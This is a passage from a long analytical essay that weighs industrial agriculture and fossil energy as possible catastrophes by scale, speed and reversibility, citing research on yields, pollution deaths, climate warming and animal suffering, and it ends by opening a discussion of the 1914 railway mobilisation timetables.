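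Borlaug would have rejected the charge that yield had displaced other goals. Five years before his lecture, famine in southern Asia had looked inevitable, and hungry people need calories before variety. He also estimated that farmers who grew the new wheat by the recommended methods raised their net income from $37 per hectare to $162. He was probably right about India in 1965. The criticism is stronger where food is already plentiful and breeders still select mainly for quantity. The UN's food agencies estimated that 673 million people went hungry in 2024, but that 2.6 billion could not afford a healthy diet.

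### How much good it did

Erisman estimates that nitrogen fertiliser fed 44 percent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008. The calculation assumes that without the fertiliser, other improvements would have raised productivity by only 20 percent between 1950 and 2000. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* notes that published estimates tend to be similar. These estimates don't count the people who would have starved, because with less nitrogen, people would have eaten less meat, ploughed more land and perhaps had fewer children. But a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and it is hard to see how farmers could have achieved that whole increase another way.

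In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) tried to isolate the effect of improved seed. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops at different times, so the economists compared crops that already had them with crops that did not, across 90 developing countries. They used each country's earlier mix of crops to estimate how much it stood to gain. Wheat and rice growers gained early, while cassava growers gained late and only a little.

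This method gives an estimate that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income in these countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010, and their population would have been 223 million larger, because the Green Revolution also lowered birth rates. It tended to reduce the area of farmland too. Gollin and colleagues calculate that income might be only half as high without the Green Revolution, but they stress that this figure is very uncertain.

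In India, infant mortality fell from about 164 deaths per 1,000 births in 1960 to 67 in 2000, while wheat yields more than tripled, according to Fenske, Mirza and Kala (2018). Health care also improved over those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that higher yields saved lives. Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, provide better evidence from surveys of mothers in 37 countries, covering about 600,000 births between 1961 and 2000. Nobody had recorded which villages planted modern crop varieties, so they estimated this from maps of local crops and national figures on the share of each crop planted with modern varieties. They then checked whether infant deaths fell faster where those varieties spread faster within the same country. They concluded that modern varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality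 in the sample fell from 18 to 8 percent, so these varieties may explain between a quarter and a half of the improvement.

UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* translates this into 3 to 6 million infant deaths prevented every year by 2000. That estimate extrapolates from 37 countries to the whole developing world, and evidence from China suggests some caution. In *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 65,362 rural Chinese infants born between 1954 and 1987. They linked better seed to an extra fall in infant mortality of about 0.14 percentage points in places with more suitable land. This figure excludes any benefit shared by all places, but it is still strikingly small. Von der Goltz and colleagues also mention one study, with a design like Gollin's, that found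 no gain in national income.

Some of the inputs harmed infants. *Seasonal effects of water quality* (Brainerd and Menon, 2014) relies on differences in planting season between Indian states, which mean that fertiliser chemicals reach their water in different months. *The unintended child health consequences of the green revolution in India* (Menon, 2013) reports that babies were more likely to die within a month of birth if their mothers were exposed to these chemicals in the month after conception. Von der Goltz and colleagues counted infant deaths from all causes, so their estimate already accounts for any such deaths in the villages that planted the seed and is closer to a net figure than most in this debate.

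### The Dust Bowl

Farming did its fastest damage before most farmers had the new seed or fertiliser. From the late nineteenth century, American settlers ploughed up the grassland of the Great Plains to plant crops. When drought killed the crops in the 1930s, nothing held the soil down and the wind blew it away. By the 1940s, many areas had lost more than three-quarters of their topsoil.

Hornbeck (2012), in *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, compared badly eroded counties with lightly eroded ones in the same state that had been similar before the 1930s. Between 1930 and 1940, farmland values fell by 30 percent in badly eroded counties and 17 percent in moderately eroded ones, relative to lightly eroded ones. Farmers could have recovered some of this loss by switching from wheat to hay and pasture, but they did so slowly, perhaps partly because they could not borrow during the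 Depression. Their adjustments made up less than a quarter of the initial loss, and many people left instead.

Seed and chemical companies adapted faster. In *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, Moscona (2025) found that breeders released more new varieties of the crops that erosion had hit hardest. The counties best placed to use the new technology had almost no lasting fall in land values. Droughts of similar size in the 1950s and 1970s did much less harm. This was a real correction, but it also made farmers more dependent on bought seed and chemicals.

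The effects on people are less clear. *Dust Bowl Migrants* reports surprisingly small effects on average wages in 1939. *The dust was long in settling* (Arthi, 2014) reports more poverty and disability among adults exposed to the Dust Bowl before birth, but Hornbeck cites another study that detected no later effects on health.

The US government set up the Soil Conservation Service in 1935 to teach farmers to plough along contours, plant windbreaks and leave stubble on the fields. Farmers had good reason to neglect this work, since much of the benefit went to their neighbours. Erosion on American cropland fell by about a third between 1982 and 2017, according to the Department of Agriculture. But soil re-forms extremely slowly. A 2021 study by Evan Thaler and colleagues used satellite images to estimate that about a third of the farmland in the Corn Belt, the maize-growing region of the Midwest,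 has lost all its carbon-rich topsoil.

### Pesticides

DDT, an insecticide that came into wide use in the 1940s, saved many lives by killing the mosquitoes that carry malaria. By 1946 US government biologists were reporting that it also killed fish and birds. Rachel Carson brought the evidence to the public in *Silent Spring* (1962), and the United States banned most uses in 1972, a correction lag of 26 years from the 1946 reports. The bald eagle, whose eggshells DDT had thinned, recovered from about 400 breeding pairs in 1963 to more than 70,000 in 2019, not counting Alaska. An international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, now restricts DDT but allows countries to use it against malaria.

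The European Environment Agency concludes that governments had more than enough evidence to act much earlier on DDT and on DBCP, a pesticide that left many of the men who used it sterile. It blames slow and sometimes obstructive companies. But its case studies mostly cover hazards on which governments acted too late, so they can't show how often that happens.

Ayanthi Karunarathne and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 14 million people had killed themselves with pesticides since 1960, mostly in rural Asia. After Sri Lanka banned the most dangerous pesticides, its overall suicide rate fell by about 70 percent, and researchers found no sign that harvests shrank.

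Indonesia also found that it could manage with less spraying. Insecticides had killed the spiders that ate a major rice pest, the brown planthopper, so spraying made outbreaks worse and encouraged more spraying. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticide products from rice fields, and rice production continued to grow.

### Nitrogen and antibiotics

Farmers used roughly 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of it in crops, meat and dairy products. Erisman reports that as cereal farming used more nitrogen, the share recovered by crops fell from about 80 percent in 1960 to about 30 percent in 2000. Some of the lost nitrogen turns back into harmless gas. The rest pollutes air and water, and in coastal seas it feeds algae. When the algae die, bacteria consume them and use up the oxygen, leaving a "dead zone" where most fish and shellfish cannot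 live.

In July 2025 the dead zone off the mouth of the Mississippi covered about 4,400 square miles, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. This was below average but more than twice the official target of 1,900. Ammonia from fertiliser and manure also forms fine particles in the air. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated in 2015 that farming's share of this pollution killed about 660,000 people a year.

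Denmark has made one of the most serious attempts at correction. From 1987 its government limited how much nitrogen each farm could use, required farmers to store manure until crops could take it up, and made them plant cover crops. Nitrogen reaching the coast has fallen by about half since 1990, and Denmark remains a major exporter of pork and dairy. Yet only 5 of its 109 coastal waters are in good ecological condition. In 2024 the government, farmers and environmental groups agreed to turn about a tenth of the country's farmland into forest and other natural habitats.

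A dead zone can recover quickly if nitrogen stops flowing into it. One in the Black Sea, which had covered up to 40,000 square kilometres, nearly disappeared in the 1990s after the Soviet bloc collapsed and its farmers could no longer afford fertiliser. The recovery shows that the damage was reversible, but it is not an example of deliberate correction, because nobody had planned it.

Antibiotics treat disease in animals and also make them grow faster. In 1969 a British government committee chaired by Michael Swann warned that routine antibiotic use on farms bred resistant bacteria, and recommended keeping medically important drugs out of growth-promoting feed. The European Union took 37 years to end the use of antibiotics as growth promoters (2006), and the United States took 48 years to do so for medically important ones (2017).

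China acted much faster over colistin, a last-resort antibiotic. In 2015 scientists there discovered a gene that spread colistin resistance among bacteria in pigs and people, and in 2017 the government banned colistin as a feed additive. The share of pigs carrying resistant *E. coli* fell from 34 percent to about 5 percent within roughly two years. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide were resistant to antibiotics. Nobody knows how much of that resistance comes from farms, and doctors' prescriptions probably account for more.

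### Water and wildlife

Some losses will outlast any change of policy. The High Plains aquifer, under much of the old Dust Bowl, has lost about 350 cubic kilometres of water since 1950, and its southern part refills so slowly that the loss is permanent for practical purposes. Irrigation from the aquifer is one reason later droughts did less harm there, so the region's recovery from the Dust Bowl depends partly on a reserve that is running out. In the Indian state of Punjab, a centre of the Green Revolution, farmers pump out more than one and a half times as much groundwater each year as is naturally replaced, and the state gives them free electricity for their pumps. The damage was worse when Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton.

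In 2023 Stanislas Rigal and colleagues analysed counts of 170 bird species at more than 20,000 sites in Europe. They found that farmland birds had declined by more than half since 1980, and that intensive farming, particularly its use of pesticides and fertilisers, was the main pressure on bird populations. Common species could recover if farmers changed their methods. But in October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the slender-billed curlew extinct. Hunters probably killed many of the curlews, and farmers drained or ploughed much of their habitat.

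### If farmed animals count

Most of the estimates so far count harm to people. If animals have moral standing, these estimates leave out most of the victims. The world's farms send more than 80 billion land animals to slaughter each year, up from fewer than 10 billion in 1961, and nearly all of them are chickens. Fish farms kill roughly 80 to 170 billion fish a year.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that if a being can suffer, its suffering matters, whatever its species. The view that mammals and birds are conscious has strong scientific support, and industrial farming exposes them to many sources of suffering. Canadian researchers raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. In a large British survey, more than a quarter of modern, fast-growing chickens had trouble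 walking shortly before slaughter.

With numbers this large, even a small weight for each animal produces a large total. If a chicken's life and death on such a farm is one eight-thousandth as bad as a human death, then 80 billion of them are as bad as 10 million human deaths, and farming reaches Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold every year.

One reply is that animals have no moral standing. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that morality consists of rules rational agents would agree on, and that animals are not rational agents. But babies aren't rational agents either, so Carruthers has to justify protecting them indirectly, by arguing that rules excluding them would be dangerous and unstable.

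Others accept that animals matter but doubt the weight assigned to them. If an animal's death counts one millionth as much as a human's, the same 80 billion animals are equivalent to 80,000 human deaths a year, which is terrible but far below the threshold. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these weights.

Defenders of meat also point out that most farmed animals would never have existed without farming. That is a reasonable defence of keeping a cow that lives well on grass, but a much weaker defence of keeping a bird that can hardly walk.

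Bostrom and Ćirković were thinking of harm to people, so including chickens stretches their definition of "catastrophe". But that is no reason to think the suffering matters less. Anyone who gives a chicken even a ten-thousandth of the weight of a person should regard industrial farming as an ongoing catastrophe by scale.

There have been some corrections. In 1964 Ruth Harrison described battery cages and other intensive methods to the British public in *Animal Machines*. The European Union's ban on the barest cages took full effect 48 years later, in 2012. Meanwhile, the number of farmed animals has grown so much that total suffering has probably increased.

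### The verdict by each test

Industrial agriculture passes the test of scale on a gross count of human deaths. Pesticide suicides alone exceed the threshold of 10 million, and air pollution from farms would reach it in about 15 years at Lelieveld's rate, even leaving aside greenhouse gases. Erisman also links explosives made from synthetic ammonia to 100 to 150 million deaths, but those belong to the history of war. By these estimates, however, industrial agriculture saves more people than it kills. Suicides and air pollution together cause about 900,000 deaths a year, while the Green Revolution's seed saves an estimated 3 to 6 million infants a year. The benefit to people would still be larger if the true number of infants saved were half that estimate. Counting harm to farmed animals could reverse this conclusion, depending on how much weight they are given.

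Judged by speed, only the Dust Bowl looks like a catastrophe. Eagle populations and dead zones can recover, but extinctions and the deepest soil losses are irreversible.

Societies can still correct problems with particular chemicals and practices, though often after a delay of several decades. They have much less freedom to abandon the whole system. In 2021 Sri Lanka, which had handled dangerous pesticides so well, abruptly banned imports of synthetic fertiliser. The government dropped most of the ban within seven months, but the next main rice harvest still fell by about 40 percent. Denmark's gradual cuts worked far better. For people, many parts of industrial agriculture are a costly misdirection, but the system as a whole has done far more good than harm.

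Drift explains the side effects of industrial agriculture better than it explains the system itself. In the Dust Bowl, for example, each farmer ploughed for sensible reasons and nobody chose the combined result. The Green Revolution was much more deliberate. Gollin and colleagues describe how aid donors funded it out of concern about hunger and fear of rural revolution during the Cold War. Different donors might also have funded research on lentils. Danish and American farmers had the same fertiliser and much the same reasons to overuse it, but their countries adopted different nitrogen policies, which is further evidence that the outcome was not inevitable.

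## Fossil energy

Manufacturers make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas or coal, so nearly half of humanity depends on fossil fuel even for its food. Burning coal, oil and gas does harm mainly through smoke, which shortens people's lives but clears soon after the burning stops, and carbon dioxide, which keeps the planet warmer for many centuries. Many countries have greatly reduced the smoke, but nobody yet knows whether they will deal with the warming in time.

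### From coal pits to power grids

England took to coal partly because it was short of wood. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, England and Wales would have needed woodland covering one and a half times their area to replace the coal they burned. As miners dug deeper, their pits flooded, and from 1712 they pumped out the water with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine. The engine used so much fuel that few people ran one far from a coal mine. Ironmasters learned to smelt ore with coke, which is baked coal, and cheaper iron helped engineers build more engines. Horses had hauled coal along wagonways for two centuries before steam locomotives took over. The owners of the Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened in 1825, built it mainly to move coal.

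Winner took this chain from David Landes, who also included the factory city because its tall mills, water pipes and sewers required enormous amounts of iron, and therefore of coal. A mine owner who bought a pump in 1750 was only trying to keep the pit dry.

Oil spread in a similar way. Refiners in the 1860s wanted kerosene for lamps and often threw petrol away until cars created a market for it. Britain's navy switched from coal to oil just before the First World War because oil made warships faster. Britain had coal but hardly any oil, so in 1914 its government bought a controlling share of a company drilling in Persia.

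Electricity companies had their own reason to grow, because a big power station that ran all day made cheaper power than a small one. American companies forecast that demand would keep doubling about every ten years, encouraged customers to use more, and built enough power stations to match the forecast. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins objected that people wanted hot showers and cold beer, not kilowatt-hours, and could have both with much less energy. Planners who treated the forecast as the goal were practicing reverse adaptation.

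### Carbon lock-in

In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), the management scholar Gregory Unruh named this dependence "carbon lock-in." He defined it as the condition of industrial economies whose technologies and institutions have developed together around fossil fuels. Lock-in slows the spread of cleaner technologies even when they appear to be better and cheaper.

Fossil energy becomes entrenched through increasing returns, where each new user makes a technology cheaper or more useful for the next. Filling stations make petrol cars more useful, so more people buy them, which makes filling stations more profitable. Institutions then form around the equipment. Regulators promise cheap power, universities train engineers to run the existing plants, and treasuries come to rely on fuel taxes. Unruh calls this arrangement a "Techno-Institutional Complex".

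Many technologies lock people in to some degree. *Carbon Lock-In*, a 2016 review by Seto, Davis, Unruh and colleagues, describes energy as an especially stubborn case because the equipment costs so much and lasts so long. The review put fossil fuels' share of the world's energy at roughly 80 percent. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that existing power stations, factories and vehicles would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for a normal lifetime. That was more than the world could then emit and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

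Unruh (2002) argued that countries might not escape their dependence on fossil fuels without an external shock. The 1973 oil crisis was such a shock, but countries responded differently. France built nuclear reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990, while the United States burned more coal.

### What people knew before 1980

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees. He expected this to take thousands of years and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued in 1938 that the warming had already begun, and he too welcomed it rather than warning against it.

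Scientific advisers gave the first official warning in November 1965, when they told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could cause harmful changes in climate by the end of the century. Three days later Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, described their findings to the oil industry's annual meeting and said time was running out. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's senior managers about the risk. Two years later a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, which is still the central estimate.

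Exxon at first responded with good research. It fitted an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the ocean, and its scientists built climate models. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 with later temperatures and judged 63 to 83 percent of the projections accurate. But from 1989 Exxon and other companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions and publicly cast doubt on the science. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years before.

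### How many people the smoke kills

In December 1952, still air trapped coal smoke over London for five days. Officials first counted about 4,000 deaths, but later researchers put the total closer to 12,000. John Evelyn had complained to Charles II in 1661 that coal smoke was ruining Londoners' lungs, but Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956.

Most of the deaths today are harder to see. Fine particles from power stations, engines and furnaces raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and lung disease, so they shorten many lives without being the sole cause of any one death. Researchers therefore have to estimate the toll. They use a model of the atmosphere to work out how much of the pollution in each place comes from fossil fuels, then apply a curve that relates pollution to the risk of dying. Their results differ by a factor of eight:

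| Estimate | Deaths a year from fossil fuels | How it links pollution to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| McDuffie and colleagues (2021) | 1.05 million | Particles only, and a short list of diseases |
| Lelieveld and colleagues (2019) | 3.6 million | Particles only, with a curve fitted to studies of outdoor air |
| Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) | 5.1 million | Particles and ozone, and deaths from all causes |
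| Vohra and colleagues (2021) | 8.7 million | Particles only, and deaths from all causes, with a steeper curve |

The estimates differ mainly because they use different curves to relate particle exposure to the risk of death. Erin McDuffie and colleagues used one from the Global Burden of Disease project, which flattens out in very dirty air, so removing the first half of the particles from Delhi's air saves fewer people than removing the second half. Karn Vohra and colleagues used a curve that assigns more risk to the same level of pollution, and they also attributed a larger share of the particles to fossil fuels. Their result is very uncertain, since the statistical range around their estimate for 2012 extended below zero. McDuffie's figure is probably too low, because it leaves out ozone and some causes of death. A toll of several million a year seems more likely than either extreme,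 and some of those deaths also count toward the toll for cars.

The total must still be very large. Fossil fuels kill 10 million people every ten years at McDuffie's rate and every 14 months at Vohra's.

### What the energy bought

Average income per person worldwide is roughly fourteen times its 1820 level, and life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73. Seto and colleagues describe cheap, reliable energy as central to all historical industrialisation. Wrigley's woodland calculation suggests that Britain, at least, could not have industrialised on wood.

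Julia Steinberger and colleagues found that growth in energy use across 70 countries from 1971 to 2014 was closely tied to growth in income, but could explain at most a quarter of the improvement in life expectancy. Vaccines, clean water and better food accounted for much of the rest. Some of these also depended on fossil fuels, as food did through fertiliser, so this estimate could understate the fuels' role.

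Fossil fuels can even reduce air pollution inside homes. About two billion people still cook over wood, dung, charcoal or other smoky fuels, and the smoke in their homes kills roughly three million people a year. A family that switches to bottled gas breathes far less smoke.

The net benefit of fossil fuels depends on when they were burned. An English town in 1850 had no other way to get so much heat and power. By 1980 a rich country could have built reactors, as France did, or wasted less energy. A country choosing a power station in 2026 can usually get electricity more cheaply from the sun or wind than from coal, so burning coal there is much harder to defend, even though coal first made such countries rich.

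### Why warming does not clear like smog

Rain washes most smoke particles out of the lower air within a week or two. When governments closed factories and emptied roads in early 2020, the sky over many cities cleared within weeks. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by 5.7 percent that year, the largest drop that CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) shows since 1960. The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere still rose, as a bath keeps filling when someone turns the tap down slightly.

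The land and ocean absorb about half of what people emit. The rest accumulates, and a substantial part of it will stay in the air for more than a thousand years. Warming is therefore close to proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted:

warming ≈ 0.45°C × (total emissions in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives 0.45 as its central estimate, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. Five years of emissions at the present rate, about 200 billion tonnes, add roughly 0.1°C.

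In 2009 Susan Solomon and colleagues used a climate model to study what would happen if carbon dioxide emissions suddenly stopped. In the model, the temperature hardly fell for at least a thousand years because two slow processes nearly cancelled each other out. The ocean kept absorbing carbon dioxide, which by itself would have cooled the planet, but it also absorbed less heat as it warmed, which kept the surface warmer. Solomon and colleagues also found that if carbon dioxide rose far enough, several regions would have dry seasons comparable to the Dust Bowl for centuries.

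Andrew MacDougall and colleagues checked the temperature result with 18 models in 2020. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the average change was a fall of 0.07°C, with individual models ranging from a fall of 0.36°C to a rise of 0.29°C. On these results, warming roughly stops when emissions do, so a great deal of further warming is not already inevitable, as people sometimes assume it is. But the warming does not reverse, and the sea keeps rising for centuries as ice melts and deep water warms.

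Cleaning up the smoke also has a cost here. Sulphur particles reflect sunlight, so removing them exposes some warming that they had been hiding.

### Emissions and temperature in 2026

From January to September 2026, the world was about 1.47°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). The twelve years since 2015 are set to be the warmest on record. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to hold long-term warming to 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now considers at least a temporary breach of that limit unavoidable.

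Fossil fuel emissions may have stopped rising. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, down 0.4 percent, but CSIRO gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so the direction is uncertain. Oil emissions fell most, probably because the conflict in Iran cut supplies, while coal emissions rose slightly. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

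Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8°C. Climate Action Tracker projects 1.9°C if governments keep every promise they have made, including long-term net-zero pledges.

### Reefs, ice sheets and forests

Some of the damage may not reverse even if people later cool the planet. Certain large parts of the climate system, called tipping elements, keep changing on their own once they pass a threshold. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster.

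In October 2025 a group of about 160 scientists, led from the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their threshold, which it put at about 1.2°C of global warming. Heat strong enough to bleach coral had reached more than four-fifths of the world's reefs since 2023. The reef ecologist Peter Mumby, among others, thought the conclusion went too far, because some corals may adapt. The IPCC expected 70 to 90 percent of reefs to disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. Even if Mumby is right about some reefs, most are in serious danger.

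The thresholds for ice are less certain. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would each tip at about 1.5°C of warming, but their ranges run up to 3°C. Losing both would raise the sea by roughly ten metres over many centuries or millennia. Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed in 2021 that a slow system such as an ice sheet can exceed its threshold for a short time without tipping, so the duration of the warming matters as well as its peak.

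Hausfather and Friedlingstein (2025) report in *Fossil-Fuel CO2 Emissions To Set New Record In 2025* that forests and oceans have absorbed about 15 percent less carbon dioxide over the past decade than they would have without climate change. According to the University of Exeter (2025), warming and deforestation together have turned the tropical forests of Southeast Asia and much of South America from absorbers of carbon dioxide into emitters.

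Some people are losing their country. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* quotes a UN warning that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun", as floods reach further inland and turn fresh water salty.

### How far the correction has gone

Clean air laws have sharply reduced air pollution. American emissions of the main air pollutants have fallen by more than three-quarters since Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, while the economy has grown several times over. China began a campaign against smog in 2013 and cut fine particles by about 40 percent over the next decade. These laws mostly required filters, scrubbers and cleaner fuel, so power companies could comply and keep burning coal.

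Carbon dioxide is harder to filter out, so cutting it mostly means replacing the fuel. Electricity from a new solar farm cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010. The price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,400 per kilowatt-hour to $108 in 2025. Governments contributed a lot to these declines. Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price from 2000, which created a market, and Chinese companies built factories to supply it with state support. Each time the world's cumulative output of panels doubled, the price fell by about a fifth. Unruh blamed increasing returns of this kind for carbon lock-in, but they are now helping solar power replace fossil fuels.

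Solar and wind have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of the UN Environment Programme's summary. Solar, wind and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising demand would otherwise have caused in 2026. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew over the past decade while significantly cutting their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. Britain, where coal power began, closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

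So far these changes have mostly slowed the rise in emissions. CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025) reports that fossil emissions in 2025 were still 10 percent higher than in 2015. Counted from the advice to President Johnson, the correction lag is already 61 years, and it will grow unless a lasting decline begins in 2026.

The outlook for future warming has improved more than emissions have. In 2011 the International Energy Agency warned that existing policies could eventually lead to 6°C or more of warming. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, expected warming by 2100 was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Climate Action Tracker's 2015 estimate was about 3.6°C.

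Part of that improvement reflects changes in how the forecasts are made. The UN Environment Programme lowered its estimate from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in 2025, but Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes about a third of the drop to a change of method. Some older forecasts also assumed that coal use would keep rising steeply, which many energy researchers now think was never likely. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, as retreat in some countries, notably the United States, has cancelled out new policies in others.

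### Worst paths avoided, or corrected too late?

On a hopeful reading, people noticed the danger, developed substitutes and turned away from the most destructive path. R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that heat would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1°C, but 9 million if it reached 2.4°C. These are rough numbers from a single model. Still, no other correction in this record could save so many people, and cheap solar power makes it unlikely that the world will go back to building mostly coal plants.

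On a darker reading, the correction began too late for reefs, glaciers and some islands. Debra Roberts, a climate scientist who worked on the UN's study of exceeding 1.5°C, says that cooling back to that level "doesn't mean we return to the same world we left". Cooling back would also be very difficult, because even the lowest path still open involves removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Each year, new methods of removal, such as machines that filter it out, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. At that rate, they would take more than 140,000 years to remove the 320 billion tonnes. Planting forests removes far more, but deforestation still outweighs it.

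Both readings are largely right, because avoiding 4°C doesn't bring back a reef that dies at 1.5°C.

Fossil energy is a catastrophe by scale, even counting only gross deaths from smoke. Based on Bressler's figures, heat deaths could also pass 10 million at the warming now expected. The benefits of fossil energy probably far outweighed its harms in the nineteenth century, but the balance has steadily worsened as alternatives improved. Fossil energy is not a catastrophe by speed, although some of its harms can be fast, as in the London smog or the European summer of 2026, for which Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 deaths.

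City air recovers from smoke, but warming can't be reversed on any timescale that matters to people now alive, even if machines that remove carbon dioxide eventually work. Societies can still correct the technology, as they have with smoke, and no country has to stay poor to give up coal. But that ability helps less when each year of delay adds to a harm that lasts for centuries.

Drift explains the first two centuries well, since people who bought steam engines were not choosing to warm the planet. After 1989 deliberate choice matters much more, because companies whose own scientists had forecast the warming paid to cast doubt on it. It is hard to say how much delay they caused. Soviet and Chinese planners burned coal just as eagerly without such companies misleading them, which suggests that lock-in would have slowed the correction anyway, though France shows that a different path was possible.

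The verdict depends on whether fossil emissions fall for several years in a row without a war or a recession. Earlier falls, after the oil crises, the Soviet collapse and the pandemic, all reversed. It also depends on how high warming peaks. By CSIRO's figures, the world has an even chance of staying below 2°C if it emits no more than 1,035 billion tonnes from now on, equal to 24 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* argues that governments could still limit peak warming to 1.7°C and then bring it back below 1.5°C. If they do, and the ice sheets remain stable, fossil energy will have been a costly misdirection with some permanent losses. If emissions are still near today's level in the late 2040s, then even if every power station built after that is solar, fossil energy will have been a catastrophe by the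 test of reversibility as well as scale.

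## Cases that ended in war, famine or lasting ruin

Cars, farms and power stations did most of their harm slowly, so people had decades to respond. These cases alone might make drift seem safer than it is. Historians have blamed runaway technology for the outbreak of the First World War and for a chemical company's alliance with Hitler. In the Soviet Union and China, planners who treated output as an end in itself drained a sea, nearly wiped out several populations of whales and helped starve tens of millions of people. Nuclear weapons could still cause even greater harm. Hardly anyone disputes the harm in these cases, but historians disagree about how much of it came from drift or reverse adaptation.

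### The railway timetables of 1914

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor said that railway timetables "imposed" the First World War on the statesmen of Europe, in a line Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. His 1954 history of European diplomacy had already portrayed the slide into war as nearly automatic once mobilisation orders went out, according to RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011).

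By 1914 the great powers could bring millions of soldiers to a frontier within weeks, but only by rail, and their general staffs had scheduled the trains years ahead. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its Schlieffen Plan relied on Russia taking longer to gather its army, so that Germany could send most of its troops against France, win in about six weeks, then move them east. The plan would fail if Russia got a head start, so when Russia mobilised, even as a precaution, Germany had to attack France quickly or give up its only prepared way of winning.

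On 28 June a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum. Over the next two days Russian ministers decided to support Serbia and began secret preparations for faster mobilisation. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, then invaded Belgium, which brought in Britain. About nine million soldiers died, along with millions of civilians.

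One episode supports Taylor. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. His staff had stopped updating their plan for a main attack in the east in 1913, so the only complete timetable was for a deployment to the west. However, Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway section, later published a book to show that the railwaymen could have turned most of the army round. Trains already on their way were difficult to stop, "though not technically impossible", as paulham writes in *War by train timetable*.

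Herwig objects in *The Marne, 1914* that no government mentioned, even in passing, a timetable that left it no choice when it decided to go to war. The plans were also less fixed than Taylor's phrase suggests. *War Planning*, a book on how the powers prepared for 1914, describes anxious, poorly informed officers who sometimes made major changes at the last minute.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts part of Taylor's case in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). At 3 a.m. on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated solution. Britain's foreign secretary was promising that mediation would give Austria satisfaction. Russia's general mobilisation cut these efforts short before anyone knew whether they would work. But Trachtenberg points out that earlier military measures had produced the efforts.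 Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing until he learned on 29 July that it had partly mobilised. Moltke pressed for action because he was receiving reports of Russia's preparations and thought Germany's position was worsening daily, so the generals were not simply obeying a schedule.

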